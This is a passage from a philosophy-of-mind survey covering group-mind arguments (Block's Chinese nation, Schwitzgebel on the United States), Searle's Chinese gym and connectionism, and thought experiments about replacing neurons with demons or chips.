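Hilary Putnam anticipated this problem in the 1967 paper in which he proposed that pain is a functional state. He added the condition that nothing capable of feeling pain divides into parts that each have the kind of organization needed for pain, because he wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single subject of pain. Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, imagines a colossal human figure that comes over the horizon, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be an enormous swarm of bees. When we decide whether to fire missiles at it, we might consider the suffering of each bee, but it seems absurd to also consider the suffering of the swarm itself.

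Block tries several ways of making the condition precise:

- If it excludes only things whose parts *all* have minds, it doesn't exclude the homunculi-headed robot, since the robot's mechanical body and sense organs have no minds.
- If it excludes anything with even one part that has a mind, it excludes pregnant women and people with sentient parasites.
- If it excludes things whose organization depends crucially on parts with minds, it excludes the colonists made of tiny spaceships, who seem to feel pain as well as anyone.

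Putnam could presumably reword the condition to exclude the robot without excluding the colonists, but Block calls this "a most ad hoc maneuver", because its only purpose would be to remove the counterexample. He also doubts that any rewording would succeed for long. Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain, and observations of these patients suggest that each half has the functional organization of a sentient being. People who have lost one half remain sentient. If each half of an ordinary brain also has this kind of organization, Putnam's condition implies that nobody with a whole brain can feel pain. Block adds that a single neuron might even turn out to have the same functional organization as some species of insect.

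Functionalists have a further reason to dislike Putnam's condition. Suppose an unconscious machine takes over each citizen's radio and responds to every signal exactly as the citizen would have. The nation's functional organization stays the same, but its parts no longer have minds, so the condition no longer excludes it. Replacing the citizens could therefore give the nation the capacity for pain. It is hard to see why a functionalist should care whether the thing that fills a role has feelings.

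### How big a crowd?

Paul and Patricia Churchland attack the intuition by arguing that we have no idea what we are being asked to imagine. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports their estimate that it would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi to represent the complexity of a mind adequately. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. We can't picture a crowd that large, so our intuitions about what it could feel are weak evidence.

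As Sayan explains, the estimate assigns a homunculus to every possible combination of an input and a state in the human machine table. Such combinations multiply extremely fast. Thirty nerve fibres already allow more than a billion patterns of input. The light-sensitive cells in one human retina number roughly 100 million, and if we treat each of them as on or off, the number of possible patterns is:

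2^100,000,000 ≈ 10^30,100,000.

One eye is therefore enough to produce a number of that size, before we count any internal states.

Sayan replies that the Churchlands are wrong to give every combination its own homunculus, and that a human mind could be simulated with far fewer. The neuron N from the earlier examples helps show why. It has three inputs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns, and a nation that worked by squares would need eight people to cover them. One person who knows the weights and the threshold can cover all eight by adding up the weights of the active inputs and comparing the total with the threshold. With 10,000 inputs, there would be about 10^3,010 patterns, but one person with a list of 10,000 weights could still cover them, though rather slowly.

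The Churchlands' number applies to one way of dividing the work, which Block doesn't have to use. But if the citizens save labour by doing what neurons do, the result is again the device on which Block says intuition fails. A crowd of manageable size may be easier to imagine and to credit with a mind.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, suggest that Block's Chinese nation seems mindless because it is so much bigger than we are that we can't see it as one thing. They imagine an intelligent being the size of a microbe travelling through a human brain. It would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, but couldn't make out an overall pattern. Philosophers among these beings might wrongly insist that there could be no intelligence there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that people who deny that the nation has a mind make the same mistake.

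The microbe example shows that failing to see a mind in a large system is weak evidence that it has none. Whether the nation has a mind depends on whether its organization is enough to produce one, and a functionalist who already thinks it is will find the example more helpful than Block would. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson limit their defence here to beliefs, desires and intelligence and leave feelings for later, although feelings were Block's main concern.

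*Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out that some retellings of Block's Chinese nation leave out the artificial body. It argues that a population that merely passes signals around, with no natural connection to the things its thoughts are supposed to be about, has no mental life like ours. Many functionalists can agree, because they include causes in the world and effects on behaviour in the roles that define mental states. Someone who pictures a billion people telephoning one another for no apparent purpose may therefore not be reacting to Block's case, in which the calls make a body walk and talk.

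The Churchlands treat the size of the system as a reason to distrust our intuition, but Roger Penrose still trusts his when he imagines a much larger system. He enlarges Searle's room to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and still finds it implausible that the computation brings about any understanding beyond that of the people who carry it out. However, a room that size is easy to picture as a great many people doing sums, and if that picture is what misleads us, adding more people won't correct it.

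### Do we expect a mind to have no parts?

Barnett explains the intuition without appealing to the size of the crowd or the minds of its members. It makes sense to ask, as he does, what it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, or Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War, but it seems absurd to ask what it was like to be the *pair* of them. Two people who pinch their arms at the same moment may each feel a pinch, but the pair feels nothing.

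Barnett then varies the example. Adding more people doesn't change our reaction. If everyone on earth were in agony, it would still seem absurd that the collection of them could be in bliss. Replacing people with mindless things doesn't change it either, since a pair of carrots seems no more capable of pain than a pair of philosophers. So neither the number of parts nor the fact that they are conscious fully explains the reaction. Barnett also rejects explanations based on how the parts are related or structured. He concludes that our naive conception of a conscious being requires it to be simple, meaning that it has no parts. On his account, this explains our reactions to the bees, the little men, the Chinese nation and even the Chinese Room.

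Barnett answers the objection that we readily call human bodies conscious, though they have trillions of cells. He says we usually mean only that a conscious being occupies the body. We can imagine waking up in Paul McCartney's body, but we can't make sense of a desk swapping bodies with a chair. We also tend to see a body as a single solid blob, and we become less willing to call it conscious once we have to think about its parts, as in Leibniz's mill.

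A case that the philosopher Peter Unger adapted from Arnold Zuboff supports this. Surgeons divide Unger's brain into halves, then quarters, and so on, until each neuron sits in its own container miles from the others. Radio transmitters keep the signals on time, and his body behaves as before. The case involves no little men, and the neurons are his own, but many people still doubt that such a scattered collection could be a subject of experience. Barnett notes that it seems much less strange to say that the collection *supports* a subject of experience, so that Unger stays conscious as long as the signals continue. Likewise, perhaps the activity of China's citizens could support a mind, even if it sounds ridiculous to say that China *is* one.

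Without claiming that conscious beings must be simple, Barnett argues that if they can have parts, an intuition that comes from expecting them to be simple gives us no reason to deny that a group of people could have a mind. This is a problem for Block and Searle, who both accept that brains, with their billions of neurons, can give rise to minds. The weak part of Barnett's case is how much he infers from pairs. A pair of carrots does nothing as a pair, so we could reasonably deny that it feels pain even if we expect minds to have parts. The Chinese nation is organized in great detail, and people might deny that it has a mind for a different reason.

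### What people say about companies

Philosophers often describe the intuition as if everybody shared it. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested what people are willing to say about groups. They asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how natural sentences about a fictional company called Acme sounded. Participants were generally comfortable with sentences in which Acme wanted, intended or believed something, but much less comfortable with sentences in which it felt great joy or vividly imagined a purple square. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people attribute beliefs and intentions based on what a thing does, but also consider what kind of body it has when they attribute feelings.

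Other researchers questioned the wording. Participants had found it more natural to say that Acme was upset about a court's ruling than that it was "feeling upset", but only the first sentence mentioned the ruling. Adam Arico later reported that such context affects how natural people find it to say that a group has feelings. In 2010, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared participants in the United States and Hong Kong and found that resistance to the idea of group feelings depends partly on culture. If so, philosophers can't treat that resistance as a fixed part of common sense.

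We can learn little about the Chinese nation directly from these experiments, because Acme is an ordinary company and nobody has organized its staff to do what the parts of a human mind do. A functionalist can agree that Acme feels no pain. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery similarly objected in 2009 that groups and individuals differ so much in behaviour and functional organization that comparing them can't isolate the effect of what they are made of. A proper test would describe two systems that have the same organization and behaviour and differ only in material.

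It is also unclear whether participants were talking about a group mind. "Acme wants to cut costs" may just mean that its managers do. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols reported in 2013 that people tend to take such sentences to be about the group's members. People's willingness to say that a company has beliefs, and their reluctance to say that it feels joy, are therefore poor evidence of whether they accept minds made of people.

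The finding about Hong Kong matters more for Block, because his argument starts from a doubt we are supposed to feel before we have a theory. If some people don't feel that doubt, he has to rely more on his arguments against the reasons for believing functionalism. But even a unanimous survey about the Chinese nation would show only how widespread the intuition is.

### Is the United States conscious?

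In 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He uses "materialism" to mean, roughly, that everything is made of matter and that conscious beings are conscious because of how their matter is arranged. He thinks the country as it already exists may be enough for consciousness, without anyone organizing the population for an hour as in Block's example.

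He begins with imaginary aliens. One species has a brain spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. Another looks something like a woolly mammoth, but has millions of tiny insects in place of neurons, and their interactions produce its intelligent behaviour. If these creatures talked with us, made plans and described their experiences, most materialists would accept that they were conscious. Refusing merely because their brains were scattered or made of insects would look like chauvinism.

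The argument can be set out as follows:

1. If materialism is true, some kinds of material organization are sufficient for consciousness.
2. They probably include the organizations of very strange aliens, among them some with scattered brains or with parts that are animals in their own right.
3. The United States appears to have the features that materialists usually treat as important in such cases. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it responds to its surroundings, pursues goals, protects itself and represents its own condition.
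4. Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

The third step is the easiest to resist. The United States wages war, counts its population and watches for asteroids, but it might do all this without anything like the organization that produces experience in a brain. It certainly doesn't share a human being's machine table, so a functionalist who thinks the Chinese nation would have a mind needn't think the United States has one. Schwitzgebel can reply that the aliens don't share our machine table either, and ask which feature they have that the United States lacks. This is a fair challenge to materialists, who have no agreed theory of consciousness that would answer it. But that disagreement is a reason to be unsure whether the United States is conscious, and it seems too strong to say that it "probably" is.

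Another reply is that a conscious whole can't have conscious parts. On integrated information theory, for instance, when systems overlap, only the one whose causal structure is most integrated is conscious, as the section "What it takes to share a brain's functional organization" explains. If each citizen is more integrated than the country, the country isn't conscious. This is less arbitrary than Putnam's prohibition, since it follows from a general theory. But it has the strange consequence that if better communications ever made the country more integrated than its citizens, the citizens would lose consciousness, even if they went on talking and voting as before.

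François Kammerer offered a more limited principle in reply to Schwitzgebel. Roughly, a whole isn't conscious if it is organized as it is because its parts consciously represent that whole. Americans pay taxes, vote and enlist partly because they think of themselves as belonging to the United States, so the principle excludes the country. It doesn't exclude a person made up of Block's tiny colonists, who think only about imitating particles. But a citizen of the Chinese nation can follow her instructions without knowing that there is a larger mind to produce, so the principle may not exclude the system that started the dispute. It also has trouble with the version of Block's case in which the colonists are trying to reproduce your functional organization. If Block is right that their aim makes little difference, you would still feel pain.

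## The Chinese gym and neural networks

The man in the Chinese Room follows rules that tell him what to do with Chinese characters. In the 1980s, a growing number of researchers studied the mind with artificial neural networks, which contained no such rules. In these networks, many simple units signal to one another through weighted connections, much like the neuron N in the earlier examples. This approach became known as connectionism. A connectionist network works in a roughly brainlike way and gets its weights from training, whereas the program in the brain simulator reply copies a particular person's brain.

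### Weights instead of rules

A typical network has a layer of input units, one or more hidden layers and a layer of output units. A pattern of activity in the input layer produces a pattern in the hidden layers, which produces another in the output layer. The weights determine which output follows from which input, and training changes them until the outputs are right.

Suppose N is an output unit that should fire when A and B are on, and stay silent when A and C are on. With its original weights of 1, 2 and 3 and its threshold of 4, it does the opposite. In a classic training procedure that Copeland describes, the trainer compares what a unit did with what it should have done, and changes only the weights from inputs that were on. Those weights go up if the unit wrongly stayed silent and down if it wrongly fired. If each correction is 1, training N goes like this:

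| Inputs on | N should | Sum | N does | New weights for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | fire | 1 + 2 = 3 | stays silent | 2, 3, 3 |
| A and C | stay silent | 2 + 3 = 5 | fires | 1, 3, 2 |

N now fires for A and B, which add up to 4, but not for A and C, which add up to 3, although nobody has given it a rule about B and C.

In a larger network, each example pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and the trainer may have to go through the same examples hundreds of times. Copeland imagines training a network to reverse each of 50 random patterns. If the sample is varied enough, the network will also reverse patterns it has never received. In a well-known experiment from the 1980s, the inputs stood for English verbs and the outputs for their past tenses.

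In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), Churchland and Churchland argued that Searle's Chinese Room argument would not apply to neural networks even if it were sound, which they doubted. In their view, the argument concerns machines that manipulate symbols according to rules, whereas a network's basic operation is to turn one pattern of activity into another. A network might learn to manipulate symbols, but this would be one skill among many.

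### People as units

The Churchlands were answering Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, which appeared in the same issue of *Scientific American*. Searle replaces the room with a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English. The men do the work of a network's units and connections, and with suitable adjustments the gym answers Chinese questions correctly. None of the men knows any Chinese, and Searle says the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have also used the name "Chinese Gym" for Block's Chinese nation, but Searle's version is about understanding a language rather than feeling pain.

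Searle doesn't explain how the men would do this, so Copeland supplies some details. The players hand one another plastic tokens, green for connections that make a unit more likely to switch on and red for those that make it less likely. Each player has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many to give. After the training above, the player for A gives N's player one green token, the player for B gives three, and the player for C gives two. N's player hands out his own tokens only if he has received at least four. During training, a trainer shouts instructions and the players correct their lists.

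Each man in the gym, like each citizen of the Chinese nation, does too little for his ignorance to be strong evidence about the whole system.

Searle later said that critics who treated the gym as an answer to the systems reply had missed its point. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, part of a 1993 exchange with Stevan Harnad, he says the gym shows that a network's formal properties, realized in just any material, can't duplicate the causal powers of neurons. His example is cocaine, which works partly by preventing neurons from reabsorbing the neurotransmitter norepinephrine. In the gym, messenger boys play the norepinephrine molecules and desks play the receptors. "Wicked witches" play the cocaine and push the boys away from the desks, so that they wander about the floor. Searle asks whether anyone would say that the whole gym now feels a cocaine high.

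Harnad replied that the example was a red herring, because nobody had proposed networks as models of how drugs work, and that the gym was a caricature rather than an argument. Searle's example also describes only what happens at some synapses, and a few synapses in a dish wouldn't feel high either, even with real cocaine. A fair test would need a gym that realized everything relevant in a drug user's brain, and few people have a clear intuition about whether such a gym would feel high.

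### One man for every network

Searle has a separate argument in the 1990 article that doesn't need the gym. It relies on the fact that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel machine can. Set out in steps, it says:

1. A serial machine can carry out any computation that a network carries out in parallel.
2. The man in the room can carry out, by hand, any computation that a serial machine can.
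3. So he can carry out the computation of any network that supposedly understands Chinese.
4. He would not come to understand Chinese solely by doing so.
5. Therefore no network understands Chinese solely because of the computation it carries out.

Searle argues that a network's parallelism doesn't help strong AI. The word "solely" in the conclusion leaves open the possibility that some network could understand Chinese, because one made of the right material might have something besides its computation.

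Searle's first step is that a serial machine can compute any *function* that a parallel one can. This guarantees only the same outputs for the same inputs. The serial machine could work differently inside, and a functionalist could object that the difference matters. Searle can easily avoid this objection by having the man update the units one at a time, like the single processor in the earlier brain simulation. The man's notebook would then contain every state of the network in the right order.

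Harnad makes a similar argument with three rooms. One contains a real parallel network that passes a conversation test in Chinese, another contains an ordinary computer that simulates the network state by state, and in the third Searle does the same simulation by hand. Anyone who thinks the real network understands Chinese but Searle doesn't has to explain why being physically parallel makes the difference. Harnad thinks that without such an explanation, the claim is as arbitrary as saying silicon has a special power to understand.

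The Churchlands give speed as a reason to care about parallel machines. All the units in a layer work at once, so a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer to process than a layer of four. An animal that has to recognize a predator quickly needs this speed. But this shows that parallel processing is useful for an animal, not that a slower system would fail to understand. Defenders of strong AI can't make speed a condition of understanding, as the water pipes example showed.

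The equivalence argument is no stronger than the original thought experiment. It extends the Chinese Room to neural networks, but someone who thinks that the room as a whole could understand Chinese will say the same when the man works through a network's computations.

### The size of the gym

The Churchlands criticized Searle's argument, but they agreed with him that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese and that fluent conversation isn't sufficient for a mind. They also thought conventional AI was unlikely to produce a thinking machine, but they based this on its poor performance. Computers carried signals about a million times faster than brains and still took much longer to recognize objects. The Churchlands thought this was a sign that computers had the wrong architecture, and that a massively parallel machine organized more like a brain might think.

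They found the gym less convincing than the room. Searle stressed that nobody in the gym understood Chinese, and they answered that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. They also worked out how many people the gym would need if it were to imitate a human brain with one person for each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" for each connection. With 10¹¹ neurons and an average of at least 10³ connections each, that is:

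10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ connections, and so at least 10¹⁴ people.

The Churchlands said the gym would need the populations of over 10,000 earths. They were right, since the world had about 5.3 billion people in 1990 and the gym needs 10¹⁴, nearly 19,000 times as many. With today's population of a little over eight billion, it would still need about 12,000 earths. Nearly all these people are children running between the players. If the players could signal to one another directly, 10¹¹ people would be enough, which is about 19 earths at the 1990 population.

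This estimate is tiny compared with the Churchlands' figure for a machine table, because it counts only neurons and connections. It also applies only to a gym that imitates a whole brain. Searle's gym only has to answer questions in Chinese, which might take far fewer connections.

Suppose someone built the full-sized gym, with every pathway modelled faithfully on a human brain. The Churchlands say that it might then be a large, slow and oddly made brain, and that we should assume by default that it would think. They don't claim to know that it would, since their theory of how brains work might be wrong. Their position is very close to the brain simulator reply, so anyone who rejects that reply's parity claim will also reject their default assumption.

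Searle says it is "of course, a possibility" that a big enough gym would have mental features that its members lack, but that this "has nothing to do with computation". In his view, if the gym did think, it would be because of what its physical parts caused. This concession fits his general position, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the whole gym has no way to learn what Chinese words mean.

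Part of the disagreement is about the word "computation". The Churchlands call the brain a kind of computer because it systematically turns inputs into outputs, but they deny that it has to be digital, run a program or manipulate symbols. Searle uses the word to mean the formal operations that a program specifies. A machine that computed only in the Churchlands' sense could have a mind without making strong AI true.

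### Copeland's two inferences

Copeland divides the gym argument into two inferences:

- No player understands Chinese, so the simulation as a whole doesn't.
- The simulation as a whole doesn't understand Chinese, so the network that it simulates doesn't.

Inferring that the simulation doesn't understand because the players don't is the same move from parts to whole that he criticized in the Chinese Room, and he thinks the mistake is even more obvious with so many people. But he expects many readers to feel that a hall of people exchanging tokens doesn't understand anything, even if the inference is invalid, so he asks whether we could conclude anything about the network from that.

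Searle's own example of the simulated storm that leaves nobody wet refutes one form of argument, and the gym argument has a closely related form:

| | Storm inference | Gym inference |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | S simulates X | S simulates X |
| Premise | X can do something | S cannot do it |
| Conclusion | So S can do it | So X cannot do it |

A counterexample to the storm inference is a case in which S simulates X and X can do something that S can't. Any such case is also a counterexample to the gym inference. Copeland concludes that the two forms of argument are either both valid or both invalid, and that Searle, of all people, should not use the gym inference.

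If the gym inference were valid, the storm inference would be valid too, and Searle would have proved the brain simulator reply while trying to refute the connectionists. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, and a computer could simulate that brain, so the computer would also understand Chinese.

Copeland's exception for exact simulations of computations, discussed earlier with the imagined water pipes, applies here too. Someone who copies every step of a long division has done the division. So if understanding Chinese is a computation, and an exact simulation of a network doesn't understand Chinese, the network doesn't either. Searle is mainly arguing against people who think understanding is computation, and they can't object to this form of the inference.

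However, Copeland sees no reason to believe that the gym contains an exact simulation. He allows that the network might have a thousand million million connections, and real people with pockets full of tokens could never reproduce them all. Someone can hold that the mind is computational without holding that a poor simulation has a mind. Searle could stipulate that there are enough players and that they make no mistakes, but Copeland thinks this would defeat the purpose of the example. The gym seemed mindless when we pictured ordinary people in a hall, and he has no firm intuitions about a world so different from ours that people could do this work perfectly.

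He is right that the stipulation weakens the evidence, but he may be wrong to suggest that it leaves none. Someone who isn't picturing a small or clumsy gym could still feel sure that handing over tokens never amounts to understanding, no matter how many people do it or how carefully. But that conviction depends on thinking about the individual exchanges rather than the organization of the whole, as a visitor to Leibniz's mill does.

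The exception is more useful to Searle in the equivalence argument. A man with unlimited time and paper can copy a network's calculations exactly, at least if each unit is either on or off. In some networks, a unit's activity can take any value between 0 and 1. The man would have to round these values, but so would a digital computer. To answer someone who says a digital computer running the network would understand Chinese, Searle needs the man's simulation to be only as exact as the computer's. He then has to show that the whole system doesn't understand, so he faces the objection about parts and wholes again.

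### Does a network manipulate symbols?

The Churchlands said networks escape Searle's argument because they don't manipulate symbols. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, thinks networks are less vulnerable to it than other programs, but rejects the Churchlands' quick explanation. "Symbol" can mean a computational token, any basic item a computation operates on, such as a 0 or a 1. It can also mean a representation, an item that stands for something. Searle's argument is about operations on tokens of any kind. Almost all connectionist models run as programs, so the argument applies to them directly.

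According to Chalmers, the two kinds of system differ in how tokens relate to representations. In traditional AI, they are the same items. A LISP program, for example, might use the tokens IS-A, CLYDE and ELEPHANT to record that Clyde is an elephant. If the programmer replaced ELEPHANT with APPLE throughout, the program would work as before. Nothing about the token connects it with elephants, so it is easy to see why Searle would call it empty.

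In many networks, the tokens are individual units and connections, while the representations are patterns across many units. Suppose a network represents an elephant by switching on units 1, 3 and 4, and a dog by switching on units 1, 3 and 5. No single unit stands for an elephant, and the two patterns overlap because the animals have things in common. Swapping the elephant pattern with the pattern for a teapot would stop the network working properly, because each unit has its own effects on the others. Changing the weights to compensate would disturb other patterns that use the same units. Chalmers calls such systems subsymbolic because they compute at a level below that of their representations.

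A network architecture isn't enough to make a system subsymbolic. If a single unit stands for "elephant", the system is symbolic. A LISP program is also symbolic, even though the computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of bits. The program always handles those bits together as one label, and any other string would work as well.

This distinction changes what we can learn from the man's ignorance. The Chinese characters he handles are themselves supposed to have meaning, and he finds none in them, whereas nobody ever thought that the inputs he adds up for N had meaning.

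Chalmers also challenges Searle's general principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He counts a system as syntactic if it works entirely by following rules. A brain is such a system at the lowest level, because its particles obey the laws of physics, and each neuron's response to its inputs doesn't depend on what they mean. Yet brains have meaningful thoughts. Chalmers therefore proposes a narrower principle, that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics *at the same level*. This rules out meaning in the token ELEPHANT but not in a pattern across many units.

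Searle has a good answer to the example of the brain. A falling stone obeys physical laws without running a program, and obeying such laws doesn't make a brain's operation purely formal either. So Chalmers hasn't shown that formal operations are ever sufficient for meaning. But he has given a reason why the most intuitive part of Searle's argument, that an arbitrary label has no meaning in itself, doesn't apply to patterns in a network. Chalmers calls it a mystery how meaning could arise from such operations, though he thinks it is equally mysterious in brains.

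Chalmers also allows that a token in a traditional program, such as ELEPHANT, might get its meaning from its interactions with all the other tokens. The meaning would then belong to a pattern of interactions rather than to the label. He considers this the most promising reply for traditional AI, although it would make the two approaches look much more alike.

Chalmers's defense of networks depends on their not being symbol systems, and he counts a network as symbolic if it merely implements a traditional program at a higher level. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought has a systematic structure that networks can explain only by implementing a symbol system. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Chalmers replied that networks could represent such structure in their own way. The dispute continues. *Language and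 Thought* (2025) argues that recent advances have made connectionist accounts of reasoning impossible to dismiss, while *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) takes the other side.

### Networks on ordinary computers

Searle noted in 1990 that connectionist programs usually ran on serial machines because parallel ones were still rare. Parallel machines are now common, but most are digital computers running programs. This makes it difficult to defend strong AI by appealing to networks. If a network understands because of its computation, the same understanding should appear when an ordinary computer or a man with a pencil carries out that computation. If it understands only when its units are physically separate and work at the same time, running the program isn't sufficient for understanding.

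Some of Searle's opponents accept that the physical arrangement matters. The Churchlands admired the artificial retina that Carver Mead and his colleagues built at the California Institute of Technology. Its analog circuits were based on a cat's retina and responded to real light in real time, and the Churchlands contrasted it with mere computer simulations. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, accepts that the standard replies fail to defend traditional AI against Searle, and proposes counting only architectures that physically resemble the brain as models of the mind. Searle could accept much of this. He thought that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and he denied only that its program would be what made it think.

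Networks have become far better at language since this debate began. *Looking forward* (2025) points out that large language models produce fluent text by numerical calculation in networks, without relying overtly on the symbolic structures of linguistic theory. But Searle granted his opponents perfect fluency from the start, so fluent networks don't refute him. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether such models understand what they read and write. These models also don't test the brain simulator reply, because their weights come from training on text rather than from the brain of someone who understands it.

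## Replacing a brain part by part

Nobody in this debate doubts that a Chinese speaker's brain produces understanding, and few people feel sure that pipes or a hall full of men with tokens would. Several philosophers have described cases in between, starting with a living brain and having something else take over its functions a little at a time. Anyone who thinks the final simulation understands nothing has to say what happens to the speaker along the way.

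### A demon at the synapses

In his 1980 comment on Searle, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that keeps them from setting one another off. Whenever a neuron fires, a tiny, extremely fast agent, whom Haugeland named Searle's demon, stimulates each connected neuron exactly as much as the blocked signal would have. The speaker still reads stories and answers questions about them, unaware of the demon.

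On the earlier estimate of 10¹⁴ signals a second, the demon has 10⁻¹⁴ seconds to handle each one, in which light travels about three thousandths of a millimetre. The argument works the same way with a large crew of demons, who would each have more time per signal.

Haugeland thinks the woman still understands Chinese, which seems right, since every neuron fires when it would have fired anyway. But he says that none of her neurons now has the right causal powers, and that the demon, who does have them, understands only English.

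In his response to the commentators, Searle called this argument "genuinely original" and accepted nearly all of it. He objected only to the claim about where the causal powers are, because he thought her neurons still have them and "just need some help from the demon". More generally, he wrote that if someone intervenes at a low enough level to reproduce the causes of understanding, rather than merely describe them, the effects will follow. He added that if someone had to wake him every morning by massaging his head, that wouldn't show that his brain lacked the capacity for consciousness.

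Searle's head massage is a poor comparison, because a person woken by a massage stays awake after it ends, whereas the speaker would presumably lose consciousness as soon as the demon stopped. A pacemaker would have been a better comparison. It can set off every heartbeat while the heart muscle still does the pumping, just as the demon sets off the neurons while they still do the firing.

So Searle's answer is defensible, but it commits him to more than he may have wanted. Unless the demon supplies neurotransmitter, a brain can apparently understand Chinese without the normal chemistry of its synapses. Searle has also accepted that a system can understand Chinese even if the agent who passes on all its signals does not. The man at the water pipes is in much the same position as the demon. Searle can say that the demon operates neurons and the man only plumbing, but then he is relying on the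 plumbing to show that the system doesn't understand Chinese, and the man's ignorance adds no further evidence.

### Chips in place of neurons

The demon leaves all the speaker's neurons in her head, but Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, imagined replacing them. Integrated circuit chips take the place of more and more of your brain cells, each programmed to respond to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. A chip in N's place would send a signal when A and C fired, but not when A and B did. Your muscles would receive the same signals as before, so you would keep talking just as you do now. Pylyshyn argued that, on Searle's view, you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. Other people would take the sounds for words, but for you they would be only noises that the circuits caused you to make. He found this astonishing and saw no good reason to believe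 it.

Searle replied that he had never claimed to prove, without experiment, that chips couldn't have intentionality. He thought doctors repairing a damaged brain might find out whether silicon could replace its electrochemistry. He denied only that chips *must* have intentionality because they run the right program. If strong AI were true, he said, the doctors would have nothing to discover, since chips, water pipes and paper clips would all have intentionality if they ran that program.

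This is a fair correction, but it is hard to see how the test would work. If the chips do what Pylyshyn stipulates, the patient says exactly what she would have said with her own neurons. When the doctors ask whether the hamburger story still makes sense to her, she says yes even if it doesn't. If she noticed that something was missing, she couldn't tell them. The section "How much of a brain a simulation must reproduce" covers the separate question of whether chips could match neurons so closely.

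### Five adjustable features

In 1981, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I*, with a commentary of their own. They suggested thinking of the various thought experiments as settings of one imaginary apparatus with five knobs. These control the material, the level of detail at which the apparatus copies a brain, its size, the size and nature of the demon who operates it, and how fast he works. Haugeland's case and Searle's room then differ as follows:

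| Feature | Brain with a demon | Searle's room |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Neurons | Paper and symbols |
| Level of detail | Cells and synapses | Concepts and ideas |
| Size | A head | A room |
| Demon | Tiny | Human-sized |
| Speed | Extremely fast | Slow |

Hofstadter and Dennett start with the demon and change only the size and speed. The woman's brain swells to the size of the Earth, and an ordinary human being goes from synapse to synapse at a human pace. He is much like the man in the room. Her synapses correspond to the bits of paper, and the arrangement of her brain is like a program that determines which synapse he should stimulate next. Searle had said that the woman understood Chinese when the demon was tiny, and Hofstadter and Dennett see no reason to change that verdict because the demon is now bigger and slower.

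When Searle reviewed their book in The New York Review of Books, he objected that paper can't give the man's brain any new powers. Dennett replied that the powers belong to the whole system, not to the man. Searle had treated Haugeland's case the same way. He didn't ask what the woman's neurons added to the demon's powers, because the demon wasn't the one who was supposed to understand.

Searle's most natural answer is that understanding stops when the material changes. He can let the demon grow and slow down as long as real neurons do the firing, and deny understanding once pipes or paper replace them. But this implies that an Earth-sized brain that takes millions of years to process one sentence understands it, which is about as hard to believe as the claim that the water pipes understand. Searle could object that neurons the size of mountain ranges wouldn't work because their chemistry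 doesn't scale up, and that Hofstadter and Dennett just assume it would.

Functionalists can also stop partway through the series. Turning the second knob from synapses to concepts replaces a copy of the speaker's brain with something like Schank's program, and supporters of the brain simulator reply needn't think that such a program understands anything. They can accept the series as far as a man who works out neuron firings on paper without extending it to the room Searle originally described.

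### Giving the demon more to do

Steven Savitt discussed the demon again in a 1982 commentary, "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator". Chalmers lists this commentary with Pylyshyn's comment among earlier discussions of neural replacement in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

The demon becomes a brain simulator if he takes over the work of each neuron as it dies. Suppose N dies first. The demon already knows how strongly A, B and C affect N, so he adds up their contributions himself. When the total reaches 4, he stimulates the neurons that N would have stimulated. Then C dies, and he does the same for C. Nothing physical now passes between C and N, and the demon only has to remember that C has "fired" when he works out N's sum. Once the last neuron has died, he reads signals from the eyes, does sums and sends signals to the muscles. Searle's man would do the same if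 he ran the brain simulation by hand inside a robot.

Searle answered Savitt in "The Chinese Room Revisited", in the same issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. His rule from 1980 already separates the two ends of this series. The demon who stimulates N reproduces a cause of its firing, while the demon who only remembers that N has fired has a description of one. With half the neurons gone, the demon reproduces some causes and only describes others. If the rule is right, the speaker presumably understands less than she did, even though she still chats about restaurants as usual.

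Cuda's case of a patient whose neurons are replaced by homunculi in a series of operations raises the same problem. Cuda takes Searle to hold that a conscious organism must be made of the proper material, most obviously neurons. Since Searle allowed that other materials might also work, a defender of his view doesn't have to say that every replacement removes something. But Searle did not have in mind homunculi who merely follow instructions.

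### Searle's silicon brain

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered what replacement might be like for the patient. Your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. As the damage spreads they add more chips, until silicon has replaced your whole brain. He describes three possible outcomes:

- Your mental life and your behaviour both continue as before.
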